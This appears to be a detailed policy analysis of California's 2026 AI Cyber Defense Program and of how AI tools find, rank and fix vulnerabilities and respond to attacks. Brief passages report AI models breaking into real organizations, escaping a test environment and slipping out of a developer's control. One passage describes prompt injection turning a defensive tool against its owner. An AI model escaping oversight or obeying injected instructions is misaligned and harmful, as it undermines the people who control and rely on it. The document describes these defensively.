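The governor ordered agencies to set up the program within Cal-CSIC and use AI there to detect vulnerabilities, harden networks and respond to incidents. His office did not name an official to lead the work. Cal OES runs the center, so the job presumably falls to its director, Caroline Thomas Jacobs. The announcement does not mention CDT, although CDT is one of the center's partners and had published its own plan for AI-based defense ten days earlier.

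The choice of Cal-CSIC to house the program is the most definite part of the directive. The center's staff already respond to incidents, and it has a legal duty to assess risks to critical infrastructure. The program will also be subject to the center's limits, above all its lack of power over utilities.

The governor's office did not say which AI tools the center would use, how many people would run them, which systems they would check first or how much the tools may do on their own. A tool for vulnerability detection might only send a utility a list of flaws. A tool for network hardening might recommend new settings or change them itself. Gizmodo wrote that the program would use AI to "identify and patch" flaws in state and local infrastructure, but the governor's office did not mention patching. At a water utility, a badly timed patch can stop a pump. Cal-Secure 2.0 calls for human oversight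 of such tools, but CDT wrote it mainly for state agencies, so it does not settle what a tool may do on a local utility's network.

It makes sense to leave the choice of tools open because AI models change so quickly that a product named in August could be out of date by winter. That doesn't explain why there is no measure of success, since the state could count how many flaws utilities repaired, and how quickly, whichever tool found them.

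### Access for local governments and utilities

The governor also ordered the state to expand access to "advanced cybersecurity capabilities" for local governments and "critical infrastructure partners". This part of the order matters most to the water utility with 800 connections, and it is the vaguest. The governor's office did not assign it to a particular agency, though Cal-CSIC is the obvious candidate because it already scans networks and responds to attacks for outside organizations.

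It is unclear who counts as a partner. The word could cover every operator of critical infrastructure in California, or only those that already work with the state, such as the public energy utilities that meet with Cal-CSIC every month. If it covers only the second group, a small water utility that has never dealt with the center might get no help. The governor's office also did not say whether the help would be free, or who would get it first if more organizations asked than the center could serve.

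The state could provide access in several ways. It could negotiate a discount and let local governments buy the tools themselves, which would suit a large city with its own security staff. It could pay for the licenses. Or Cal-CSIC could run the tools for a utility and call when something needs attention. This last option would be by far the most useful for a utility with three employees, because nobody there has time to learn a new system and read its alerts.

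The announcement describes the expanded help as "including AI-enabled defenses", so it can cover ordinary tools and services too. Including them is sensible because the most urgent repairs after the July attacks on water systems were simple.

### The AI cybersecurity officers

The instruction about officers is to "designate an AI Cybersecurity Officer in every state agency." An agency can comply by giving the title to an existing employee.

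In California, "state agency" commonly means either a cabinet-level agency, such as the Government Operations Agency, or any department, board or commission. There would be around ten officers under the first meaning and well over a hundred under the second. The governor's office also did not say whether it expected an officer in bodies outside the governor's direct control, such as the office of the separately elected Attorney General.

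The officers' duties are just as uncertain. They might defend their agencies against attackers who use AI, secure the AI tools their agencies use, or both. Gizmodo wrote that a team of the officers would also supervise the program's work on state and local infrastructure. The governor's office did not give them that role, and an officer in the parks department seems poorly placed to supervise repairs at a city's water plant.

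The August announcement does not specify duties, qualifications or an approval process for the AI cybersecurity officers. The California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT* lists a 2010 governor's order that was more specific about a similar post. It described the requirements and duties of agencies' information security officers and made them subject to the approval of the state's chief information officer.

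An AI cybersecurity officer's powers could matter in an emergency. Suppose an AI tool detects a strange login at night on a server that controls the pumps at a state prison, and recommends disconnecting the server. If the officer has the authority to order that, the agency can act within minutes. If the officer can only advise, the agency must first find someone who does have the authority, and the new post has added a step. A small board would probably give the title to its existing information security officer, which would avoid arguments about who is in charge but add work for security staff who were already short of time.

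### Whether it was an executive order

Lilia Hernandez called the directive "a new executive order" but gave no order number. She was writing for the California Special Districts Association, which represents local bodies such as water districts. The governor's office wrote that Newsom "is directing" agencies to act and used the term "executive order" only for his earlier orders.

The distinction is partly a formality, since the California Department of Technology defines executive orders as "policy directives to state agencies". But a formal order has a recognizable format. Newsom's March order on AI procurement has a number, cites his authority under the state constitution and statutes, and sets out numbered commands with deadlines. He issued another formal order on AI on September 18. That time his office used the term "executive order" in the headline of its announcement, *Governor Newsom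 issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), and linked to the signed text, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

The August directive was most likely an instruction to agencies without a formal executive order behind it. Newsom's office publicizes his orders and would have had no obvious reason to omit the number and title if this had been one. The numbering leaves a little room for doubt. The California Transit Association identifies an order on public transportation as N-7-26, and the September order is N-9-26, so there should be an N-8-26 in between, which could in principle be the August directive.

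This makes little difference to the heads of those agencies. Newsom appoints most of them and can dismiss them, so they have good reason to follow an instruction in either form. It matters more to lawmakers, reporters and local officials, who can use a published order to check what an agency had to do and by when. Anyone could read the March order and work out that its first recommendations were due on July 28.

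A formal order also remains in effect until a governor rescinds or replaces it. Governor Jerry Brown created Cal-CSIC with such an order on August 31, 2015, and the Legislature put the center into law before he left office. The AI Cyber Defense Program had no law of its own when Newsom announced it, and his term ends in January 2027. His successor could let the program lapse without asking the Legislature or publicly revoking anything.

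### Why it cannot bind a private utility

A formal order would not have given Newsom power over utilities either. He can direct state agencies because he heads the executive branch, but private water companies and water districts with their own elected boards are outside that branch. To make them change a password, the state needs a law, or a regulation that a body such as the State Water Board adopts under a law.

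Governors can sometimes reach private companies indirectly. *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the March order is "not enforceable in and of itself" but directs agencies to take actions that will bind companies. The state can do this because it is a large customer, and companies that want its business have to accept its terms. This gives the state little influence over a utility that sells water to 2,500 people and never bids for a state contract.

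The state could instead attach conditions to the help it offers, as Cal OES did with free MS-ISAC membership. For example, it could offer free scans to utilities that agree to repair serious flaws within 30 days. But the utilities with the fewest staff might be the most likely to decline.

### The 120-day deadline

Gizmodo reported that Newsom's directive gave state officials 120 days to send him a completed plan for carrying out the program. Counting from August 10, the deadline was December 8, 2026, which was still two days away as of December 6.

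Gizmodo's report is the only source for this deadline. It is not in the governor's announcement, and neither Industry Insider nor Hernandez mentioned it. Gizmodo may have seen a fuller version of the directive or asked the governor's office about it. Or it may have confused the directive with the March order, which gave agencies 120 days for several tasks. The deadline is plausible, since a program with so few details would need a plan, but it is less certain than the three instructions.

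A good plan could answer most of the questions the announcement leaves open, including who qualifies for help and what the officers may do. But Gizmodo described a plan for the governor, not for publication, so the state could meet the deadline without local governments learning what it had decided.

### Why it is not a fund

The governor's announcement contains no appropriation, account or sum of money for the program. The only dollar figures in it are the proposed $707 million cut to CISA and the $1 billion in federal money that Congress gave the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program. Gizmodo reported no state money either, so the word "fund" in its headline was wrong.

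Under California's constitution, the state can spend money from its treasury only if a law appropriates it, so Newsom could not have created a fund with new state money just by announcing one. Agencies can still begin by reassigning staff and using tools they already pay for.

Some parts of the directive will be easier to carry out with existing money than others. Naming an officer costs little if an existing employee takes the title. Giving AI-enabled defenses to local governments and utilities would cost more. Cal OES had expected to need extra money and staff even for the AI playbook, a much narrower task. Without new money, the wider access that small utilities need is the part most likely to be reduced or delayed.

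Hernandez wrote that the order "aims to offset" the proposed federal cuts, but the announcement included no money, so it could not offset a loss of federal spending. At most, California could use its existing staff to provide some of the same services.

### The officials' reasons

Newsom presented the program as a choice to build defenses rather than wait for the next crisis. Nick Maduros, who heads CDT's parent agency, the Government Operations Agency, said AI was changing the opportunities and risks in government cybersecurity. He wanted the state to use AI for defense while preparing for the threats AI creates.

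Thomas Jacobs gave the most practical reasons, saying the program would help Cal OES and its partners detect threats sooner, share information more efficiently, strengthen defenses and respond faster. People outside Cal-CSIC will be able to tell whether the program has made it faster only if the center publishes how long it now takes to detect an attack and send help.

The governor's office also argued, without giving an example, that attackers were using AI to work "more cheaply and effectively than ever". Still, attacks that take less work are a good reason to worry about small utilities in particular. A criminal who must spend a week breaking into a network will probably choose a victim that can pay a large ransom. If AI cuts that to an hour, a utility with 800 connections becomes worth attacking too.

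### The Assembly hearing

Two State Assembly committees had scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity for 11 a.m. the same day. The Select Committee on Cybersecurity, whose chair, Jacqui Irwin, had written AB 979, held it jointly with the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers use informational hearings like this one to question experts, not to vote on bills or budgets.

The California State Assembly planned a two-hour hearing. Anthropic and OpenAI were to open with 50 minutes on what their models could do, including questions from members. Cal OES and Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, were to have 40 minutes on the state's preparedness. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research center in California, was to have 15 minutes on how to evaluate cyber risks from AI, and the public was to have five minutes.

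The speakers were a sensible choice for learning about the threat, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently disclosed break-ins by their models. But both companies sell AI, and Palo Alto Networks sells cyber defenses, so all three stood to gain if the state bought more of either. The agenda did not include a city, county or water utility, the organizations whose defenses Newsom wanted to improve. A utility manager could have told lawmakers whether a small staff had time to use an AI tool.

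The committees' background paper discusses Cal-CSIC, CDT and SB 53, but not the AI Cyber Defense Program. The committees probably prepared the paper before the announcement. Because Cal OES was on the agenda, lawmakers had an early chance to ask about the program's cost and powers.

### How accurate the announcement was

Newsom's office got the main events right but was imprecise about several details. It wrote that AI systems had carried out sophisticated cyber operations "during controlled testing environments". That is true of Anthropic's early tests of Claude Mythos Preview, but it understates the summer's break-ins at real organizations, which are the best evidence for the governor's program. The California State Assembly's paper for the hearing is more accurate and describes an escape from the test environment.

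It also said, correctly, that SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report "certain critical safety incidents" to the state. But the law's definition of these incidents leaves a large gap, since the break-in at Hugging Face apparently did too little harm to count. Within six weeks, in September, Newsom asked for expert recommendations on extending the definition to cases like Hugging Face, in which a developer loses control of a model.

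The governor's office described the Minnesota incident as a "suspected Iran-linked cyber operation" that affected more than 30 utilities. The number is correct, and "suspected" is fair. But the office attributed the warning to federal officials without explaining that the FBI had declined to name a suspect.

Its comparisons with federal policy contain errors. It correctly described the $707 million cut as a proposal, but also listed it among programs that "are being scaled back", although Congress had not approved it. The Oakdale Leader's *AI cyber defense program now under consideration* stated more clearly that Congress would decide how much CISA received. The governor's office also called the cut "about a 30% reduction", but that figure fits only CISA's operations account.

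The governor's office correctly said that federal funding for MS-ISAC had ended in late 2025. It also described the service as "transitioning" to paid membership, but that transition was over by August 2026. The office did not mention California's statewide membership, though doing so would have made the state look better.

It understated the federal retreat by leaving out that the grant program's authorization had already expired. It also credited Congress with advancing a renewal bill that had stalled in the Senate. These mistakes do not all favor Newsom, so they look more like careless drafting than a consistent attempt to exaggerate.

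The announcement also presents the program as the next step after Newsom's executive orders of 2023 and 2026. MeriTalk also pointed readers to Cal-Secure 2.0, which is more closely related to the new program than either order is.

### First reactions

Early coverage mostly summarized the announcement. Law360 called the plan novel in its headline, *Calif. Unveils Novel AI Cyber Defense Plan For Critical Assets*, in line with the governor's claim that it was the first in the nation. Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Governor Announces New AI Cyber Defense Program to Protect California’s Critical Infrastructure* reproduced the officials' statements almost word for word. Industry Insider, which covers state technology for companies that sell to government, emphasized that the directive reached beyond state agencies to local governments.

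The Oakdale Leader described the program as "under consideration" in its headline. This was wrong in one sense, since Newsom had already told agencies to establish it, but it fairly conveyed that no program was operating yet that week.

Gizmodo was the most openly critical, but it criticized Trump and raised no objection to California's plan. It accused the White House of "petty malice" toward CISA in the budget request and linked this to Trump's 2020 firing of the agency's director, Christopher Krebs, for rejecting his claims of a rigged election.

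Industry Insider, MeriTalk, the Oakdale Leader and Gizmodo quoted only Newsom and his officials about the program. None asked a utility manager whether the offer would help, or an independent expert whether Cal-CSIC could deliver it without more money. Hernandez's post was a friendly summary for the special districts, but it did not say whether their association supported the program or how a district could apply for help. The governor's office had not told the districts how to apply either.

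## How AI finds flaws, hardens networks and helps answer attacks

Newsom's office did not explain how AI would detect vulnerabilities, harden networks or respond to incidents. The most detailed public explanation is *Defending at the Speed of AI*, a guide that accompanies Cal-Secure 2.0. CDT's Office of Information Security and Cal-CSIC published it for state agencies' chief information officers. It does not apply to water districts, though they could follow most of it.

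### California's instructions to its agencies

The guide covers twelve areas. The first eight are ordinary security measures: fixing known flaws, protecting the outer edge of the network, dividing it internally, shortening patch deadlines, keeping an inventory, replacing unsupported equipment, improving logs and practicing recovery. The ninth covers measures for blocking and containing attacks that managers have approved for use in advance, and the tenth covers AI. The last two cover accountability and cooperation between agencies.

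Only one area in twelve is mainly about AI. That seems right, because an AI tool cannot search logs that nobody kept or protect a server that nobody knew about. The office warns that an agency skipping ahead to the later areas will get "dashboards that look modern over a posture that is not".

The guide also gives agencies a timetable for their first year.

| Period | Ordinary security work | Work with AI |
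|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | Fix the ten worst known flaws exposed to the internet; cut the deadline for critical exposed flaws to hours; start the inventory; rehearse an AI-driven breach | Try AI on one type of alert and measure the time saved |
| First 90 days | Separate the login, backup and server management systems; require multi-factor authentication for administrators; expand logs; name a contact for Cal-CSIC | Prepare logs that AI tools can read |
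| First 365 days | Set up a team for vulnerabilities; replace the riskiest unsupported equipment | Use AI to review code, simulate attacks and trigger containment |

The office calls this timetable "aggressive but realistic". Many agencies will probably miss it, since four in five blamed staff shortages for their slow progress under the old plan. The guide advises smaller agencies to use patching and monitoring services from CDT and Cal-CSIC instead of building their own, which will work only if those services have the capacity to serve them.

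The reason for the hurry is that working methods of attack reportedly now appear much sooner after a flaw becomes known. The California Office of Information Security puts the time at about eight months in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and less than a day in 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a study for the security company VulnCheck, found a much slower pace. Among flaws that attackers used, the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

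These figures measure different things. A method of attack can exist for months before anyone uses it or detects its use. Both figures fell, so agencies have less time than before, but most will not face an attack on every new flaw within a day.

The office acknowledges that its twelve areas of advice will not stop a criminal who imitates an executive's voice or face, and will miss some new kinds of flaws. Agencies should assume that some attacks will succeed. The guide also describes tests in which a Mythos-class model failed to break into a modern, fully patched network and struggled against a simulated industrial system. Newer models are more capable, so agencies should not count on that result. In the same tests, the model was highly effective against outdated software, setup errors and reused passwords, all of which agencies can fix now.

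### Finding and confirming a flaw

Vulnerability detection starts with an inventory, because defenders cannot check machines they don't know about. A water district might list its office computers, billing server and pump controllers but miss a cellular modem that a contractor installed years ago. Software can build the list from network traffic, login records and a scan from outside. AI can help by matching records that describe the same machine differently and by flagging devices that fit no record. Someone at the district still has to find out what the modem does and whether the pumps depend on it. Some old controllers stop working when a scan sends them unexpected messages, so it is safer to detect those by listening to network traffic.

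The next step is to look for flaws, either by scanning or by reviewing code. A scanner compares the versions and settings of installed software with lists of known flaws. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment released on November 20, describes how generative AI lets scanners adjust their scans to newly known flaws and to network activity. Code review looks for flaws that nobody has recorded yet. A model checks a program's source code for mistakes, such as a missing check on the size of an input, and can write a small test to see whether a mistake causes a failure.

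A water district can use the first method but rarely the second, because the manufacturer usually doesn't share the controller's source code. State agencies that write their own software can use both. The guide tells them to start by asking AI to review each code change, and later to have that review run automatically before a change takes effect.

AI models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

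Someone must confirm that a flaw reported by an AI model is real. Anthropic has used Claude to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and keeps a public count of the results. It pays six outside security firms to reproduce the findings (Anthropic, 2026). By November 2, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2 percent of them to be real.

The programmers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a very different experience. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) states that project leader Daniel Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. The rest were still undecided.

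Both results can be right. The 94.2 percent covers only the findings that the firms checked, about a sixth of the total. Anthropic had also begun sending unchecked reports to projects that agreed to receive them. The firms count a flaw as real even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainers do not plan to fix it. Curl is also a single project, whose experts know which parts of its code an attacker can reach. A defender without such experts has to spend time on false alarms or trust the tool.

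### From a finding to a fix

Anthropic's count shows how few findings have led to a patch so far.

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 that may contain false alarms | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

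VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted fewer fixes in the detailed ledger behind this count. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 5,276 remained after removing duplicates and reports that Anthropic withdrew. Poireault reported that 217 of these (about 4 percent) were marked fixed, 4,866 more had gone to maintainers, and 193 had not yet been sent.

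*Glasswing*, a German analysis (Cornelißen, 2026), compared the two counts. Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, but it is only 12 percent of the reported flaws.

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, considers the results a failure. It points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while the models produced almost 12,000 new findings. Its criticism of the burden on maintainers is fair, and curl supports it. But the low share of fixes is a weaker measure of how useful the findings are, because more than 4,600 of the ledger's entries were less than two months old and some maintainers had not had time to deal with them. The ledger also leaves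 out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products through Project Glasswing.

Anthropic identified the bottleneck in fixing flaws as people's capacity to check findings, report them, and design and deploy patches. AI can also help here by drafting and testing patches, but someone who knows the software still has to judge whether a patch removes the flaw without breaking something else.

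Repairs go faster when the organization that finds a flaw also controls the software. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though these may include many simple setup errors. Checking each finding before reporting it also seems to help. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI-based search that does this, reports that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. That is far better than 12 percent, though the figure is self-reported and the project is small.

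A patch protects a water district only once it is installed. If the flaw is in open-source code inside a pump controller, the manufacturer has to add the patch to its own software, and the district then has to install it. Each step can take months. Meanwhile, the patch can help attackers. Google researchers told Greig (2026), in *Google*, that hackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and work out what changed. A utility that hasn't installed a released patch can therefore be in more danger than before the release.

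### Ranking the flaws

Defenders cannot patch everything at once, and the number of known flaws is growing quickly. VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by November 13, more than double the total for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches. Microsoft published 1,415 advisories in October, up from an average of about 100 a month before June.

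Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that they had exploited one of Microsoft's October flaws when the company released the patches. For all software, Garrity put the share at about 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, dividing the 495 flaws newly known to be exploited by the number published in those six months. This ratio is a useful rough guide, but it is not the chance that a new flaw will ever be exploited, because attacks can begin years after publication.

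The share of published flaws that attackers exploit has fallen mainly because the number published has grown so much. The number exploited is still rising, and Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attackers have also used only a small share of the flaws found with AI, 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, or 1.3 percent.

A defender with limited time should therefore look for the few flaws that matter. Severity scores are a poor guide because they describe how much damage a flaw could do in general, not whether an attacker can reach it on a particular network. AI tools can make the problem worse by overstating severity. In a VulnCheck comparison that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

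CISA offers a better method, based on four questions, in a directive it issued to federal agencies in June 2026. Can someone reach the system from the internet? Have attackers already used the flaw? Can they automate the whole attack? Would they gain partial or full control? In the worst case, an agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether an intruder has already gotten in. A water district can use the same questions at no cost.

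AI can answer much of this quickly by combining the inventory with reports of attacks. It is worse at judging what a failure would mean. A tool may not distinguish a flaw in the computer that prints water bills from one in the computer that sets the chlorine dose, but an operator will know the difference at once.

Ranking is also less reliable because reports of attacks are incomplete. VulnCheck runs real, deliberately vulnerable machines to observe attackers. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, of which CISA had added only 12 to its own catalog. VulnCheck sells a competing service, but the gap is large enough that a flaw's absence from CISA's catalog does not reliably mean attackers aren't using it.

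California's guide goes further and tells agencies to assume that attackers are using, or soon will use, every flaw. This is good advice against complacency, but it does not help agencies decide what to patch first. More usefully, the guide also tells them to weigh whether a flaw is exposed, whether an attacker can reach it, what damage would follow and what current attackers are doing.

### An illustrative example

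Suppose a scan of a water district's network finds 400 flaws, and the staff can patch ten a week. The district and all the numbers in this example are invented, except for the two sets of severity ratings and the 1.4 percent share of flaws that are exploited. At that rate, attackers would use about six of the 400. A real district might have more exploited flaws, since scans tend to find flaws in popular products that attackers like to target.

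The staff will need 40 weeks to patch everything. What matters most is how soon they reach the six dangerous flaws.

| How staff order the work | Average week in which they patch a dangerous flaw | Typical week for the last of the six |
|---|---|---|
| In no particular order | 20.5 | 35 |
| Severity ratings first, with 91.5% rated critical or high | 18.8 | 32 |
| Severity ratings first, with 51.3% rated critical or high | 10.8 | 18 |
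| Good ranking: five of the six among the first 40, one missed | 5.8 | 23 |
| Perfect ranking | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows the effect of exaggerated ratings. If the tool calls 366 of the 400 flaws urgent, sorting by urgency saves less than two weeks on average, even if those 366 include all six dangerous ones. Less exaggerated ratings cut the wait almost in half.

Good ranking cuts the average wait from about 20 weeks to six, without anyone working faster. But the one flaw that the ranking missed typically waits until about week 23, and an attacker needs only one flaw to get in. A district should therefore keep working through the rest of the list and not treat a low rank as proof of safety.

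The example leaves out false alarms and newly discovered flaws. If checking whether a finding is real takes half an hour, 400 findings will take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time, before the first patch. Scans will also keep finding new flaws. If they add five a week, the staff will need 80 weeks to clear the list. If they add more than ten, the staff will never finish and will always have to rank what remains.

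A week is also a long time to leave a flaw unpatched when attackers are already using it. Under CISA's rule for federal agencies, the staff would have to fix the worst flaws in the first three days. With perfect ranking they could do so, because six patches take little more than half a week's work.

### When control equipment cannot stop

The example assumes that staff can install any patch they choose, but at a water district they often can't. Suppose two of the six dangerous flaws are in pump controllers. One has a patch, but installing it means stopping the pump, which the district can do only when demand drops in winter, 20 weeks away. The other has no patch because the manufacturer no longer supports that controller.

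Even perfect ranking now leaves the district exposed. Staff can fix four flaws in the first week, but they must wait until week 20 to fix the fifth, and the sixth stays open until the district buys a new controller. If that takes 40 weeks, the average wait rises from one week to almost 11, about the same as with the more moderate severity ratings. The main limits are now how often staff can stop a pump and how soon the board will pay for new equipment, rather than how many patches staff can install. A better scanner wouldn't let staff stop pumps more often or make the board pay sooner.

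Isolation can help much sooner. In the first week, staff could disconnect both controllers from the internet and let only one closely guarded computer communicate with them. An attacker would then have to break into that computer first. The California Office of Information Security recommends aggressive isolation for unsupported systems that an agency cannot yet replace, and recommends that a senior official formally accept the remaining risk.

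Elsewhere, the guide tells agencies to stop assuming that such substitutes for patching give them extra time. That warning makes sense for an agency that has put off installing an available patch. But for a controller with no patch, isolation is the best protection available until it is replaced.

A ranking that accounts for isolation can also go out of date. Once the controllers are off the internet, a tool will correctly move their flaws down the list. If a contractor later plugs in a modem to avoid driving to the site, the flaws become urgent again, and the district will not know until the next scan. Someone has to repeat the scan regularly and tell contractors not to reconnect anything without asking.

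### Hardening the network

Network hardening matters even where patches exist, because many attacks don't rely on a software flaw. GAO describes a February 2026 case in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack. The attacker used stolen login details to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

A good first use of AI is to compare what each account is allowed to do with what its owner has done, then suggest removing the unused access. If a billing clerk's account can open the pump controls but never has, the clerk probably doesn't need that access. A person should approve the change, because rarely used access can still be important. An operator may need remote access to a pumping station only in a flood, and a tool with records from only three dry months would suggest removing it. For the same reason,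 the guide tells agencies to test their emergency access procedures before they need them.

The next task is to separate the office network from the controls. The California Office of Information Security recommends blocking all traffic between parts of a network except what someone has specifically justified. Agencies should first map which machines communicate with each other. AI can help by sorting through the records and proposing rules. Staff then run the rules in a trial mode that logs what the rules would have blocked without blocking anything, and enforce them only once the log looks right. Every exception has an owner and an end date.

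The trial matters most for operational technology. A clerk who is blocked from a shared folder will call to complain, but if a rule blocks the tank's water level reading, the pump may not start. A short trial will also miss some infrequent connections, such as those used in a yearly test of a backup pump, so an operator should check the list from memory too.

Checking settings is the simplest of these jobs and perhaps the most useful for small utilities. A tool compares each machine's settings with an approved setup and reports differences, such as a factory password, an outdated way of logging in or a control page open to the internet. Conventional software can do much of this. AI is more helpful for explaining the results to non-specialists, for example by showing a water operator which controller menu contains the password and what will happen when it changes.

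A tool can also make such changes by itself, which is when it can do the most harm. A wrong automatic change could disconnect a treatment plant from its operators, whereas a wrong recommendation wastes a few minutes. One of the 16 policy options in GAO's assessment is to require a person to authorize consequential actions that an AI system initiates. At a utility, that should cover any change to the equipment that moves or treats water. Automatic changes are easier to justify on office computers, where staff can usually reverse a mistake before customers notice.

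### Responding to an attack

Incident response begins with alerts, and most alerts are harmless. An employee who forgets a password can trigger the same warning as an intruder guessing it. AI can group related alerts, add information from other records and suggest which group to examine first. For example, a login to the billing server from abroad at 3 a.m. might be an employee on vacation. If the same account then tries to reach the pump controls, the two events together justify a phone call.

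If the tool raises too many false alarms, staff will start to ignore it, and if it dismisses a real attack as routine, nobody may investigate the attack. The tool's accuracy also depends on the logs. The office calls inconsistent logs "a hard limit" on AI-based defense and lists common gaps, such as services that can record logins but haven't been set up to do so. An attacker who can change or switch off the logs may go unnoticed, so agencies have to protect the logs too.

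The guide also recommends decoys, such as a fake administrator account that no employee uses. Anyone who tries to log in with it is almost certainly an intruder or someone testing the defenses. A decoy gives a small staff a warning that is easy to interpret, with or without AI.

The next step is containment, where speed matters most. The guide advises agencies to decide beforehand which actions a tool may take by itself when the evidence is strong, such as disconnecting a computer, blocking traffic or canceling a login. Managers should also agree beforehand on how much disruption they will accept, and agencies should practice containment and measure how long it takes.

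Approving a type of action before an emergency can reconcile this advice with GAO's option of human authorization. A water district could let a tool disconnect any office computer at any hour, since at worst a clerk could not work until morning. It could require a call to the duty operator before the tool acts on the control network. The operator may know that the strange traffic comes from a contractor, or may need ten minutes to send someone to the pumps before the control screens shut off.

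If a tool has to wait for a person, an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face might finish before an operator answers the phone. This is another reason to separate the control network beforehand, so that a tool can cut the link to the office without stopping the pumps.

Recovery is slower and depends less on AI. A model can reconstruct the attack from thousands of records, as Hugging Face's staff found, and compare a restored machine with its approved setup. But people have to decide whether the intruder is gone, which systems to restore first and when the water is safe to supply. If they restore a backup the attacker has altered, they may have to start again.

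The guide therefore tells agencies to keep backups that nobody can change and that an infected computer cannot reach. It also tells them to practice restoring a whole service, including in drills where the backups have failed too, and to measure the time until people can work again rather than until the data returns. Its other recommendation is that they plan to run essential services by hand.

### The AI tool as a target

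A defensive AI tool needs to read a lot of sensitive information, and it may be able to disconnect machines or change settings. Anyone who takes control of it gains the same access. Garrity counted 28 flaws in AI products that attackers were known to have exploited in the first half of 2026. In attacks on LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, VulnCheck saw intruders steal login details, install cryptocurrency-mining software and try to move to other machines.

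An attacker may not need such a flaw, because language models can mistake text in the material they process for an instruction. The attacker could hide an instruction in an email or log entry to treat a certain account as trusted, and a badly protected tool might follow it.

California's guide tells agencies to limit what each AI agent can reach and how much damage it could do, decide when it must ask for help, and make sure a person can stop it. They should also protect the agent's instructions and information sources as carefully as its access rights. A small utility could sensibly start with a tool that can read alerts and send recommendations but cannot change anything. It would be slower, but an attacker who took control of it could not use it to stop a pump.

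GAO suggests a fallback for critical security tasks, such as fixed rules or a manual procedure, in case an AI system becomes unavailable or behaves unexpectedly. A utility that relied on Cal-CSIC to run its tools would also need a fallback, because an attack that cut its internet connection would cut it off from the center.

### How much testing supports these tools

GAO based its assessment on published research, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts, and did not test any tools. The experts identified practical obstacles such as cost, poor data and a shortage of staff who understand AI. They also found no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI works for attack or defense. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies reached the same conclusion about measurement. They expect recent advances to favor attackers in the near term, but describe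 how AI could later let defenders check, repair and monitor their systems continuously.

The controlled tests with the clearest numbers measure the models' technical skill. Besides the CyberGym results, the guide cites a comparison in which a frontier model produced 181 working attacks on a web browser, while the previous generation produced two under the same conditions. Both tests are good evidence that AI can find flaws and that attackers could use it, but they don't measure whether a county or water district that buys an AI tool suffers fewer or shorter attacks.

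Despite this uncertainty, the California Office of Information Security wants agencies to require their security staff to use AI agents, arguing that voluntary adoption has not overcome old habits. GAO's more cautious options include checking a tool's output before and during use, assessing whether it adds enough value, and keeping unpredictable AI out of consequential tasks until someone has certified it. California's approach is reasonable for sorting alerts, because a person can still catch mistakes, but it would be better to test agents before using them for automatic containment.

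The guide's 30-day trial offers a way to do that. An agency is supposed to use AI on alerts of one type and measure how much faster staff sort them. Speed alone would be misleading, since a tool can save time by dismissing every alert. The agency could also stage a few harmless attacks without telling staff which attacks are staged, then count how many the tool catches and how many false alarms it raises.

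## Other government and industry programs with the same aim

Newsom's office presented the AI Cyber Defense Program as the first in the nation and contrasted it with a federal retreat. But ten weeks earlier, Trump had told federal agencies to help local utilities get AI-based defenses, and his administration launched two related programs by the end of August. Members of Congress, other states and private companies have also made plans.

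### The June 2 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. One paragraph of the order closely resembles what Newsom later ordered. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to expand AI-based defenses for state and local authorities and infrastructure operators, "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Where appropriate, these groups could also get access to frontier models with advanced hacking abilities.

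CISA only had to "facilitate" this access, which could mean anything from paying for a tool to publishing a list of products. Trump did not say how many utilities should get help or who would run the tools for a utility with three employees, and neither did Newsom in his directive.

The order provided no new money. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget to look for existing grants that could go to applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". Those grants might help a software company or a university, but not a water district that needs a new pump controller.

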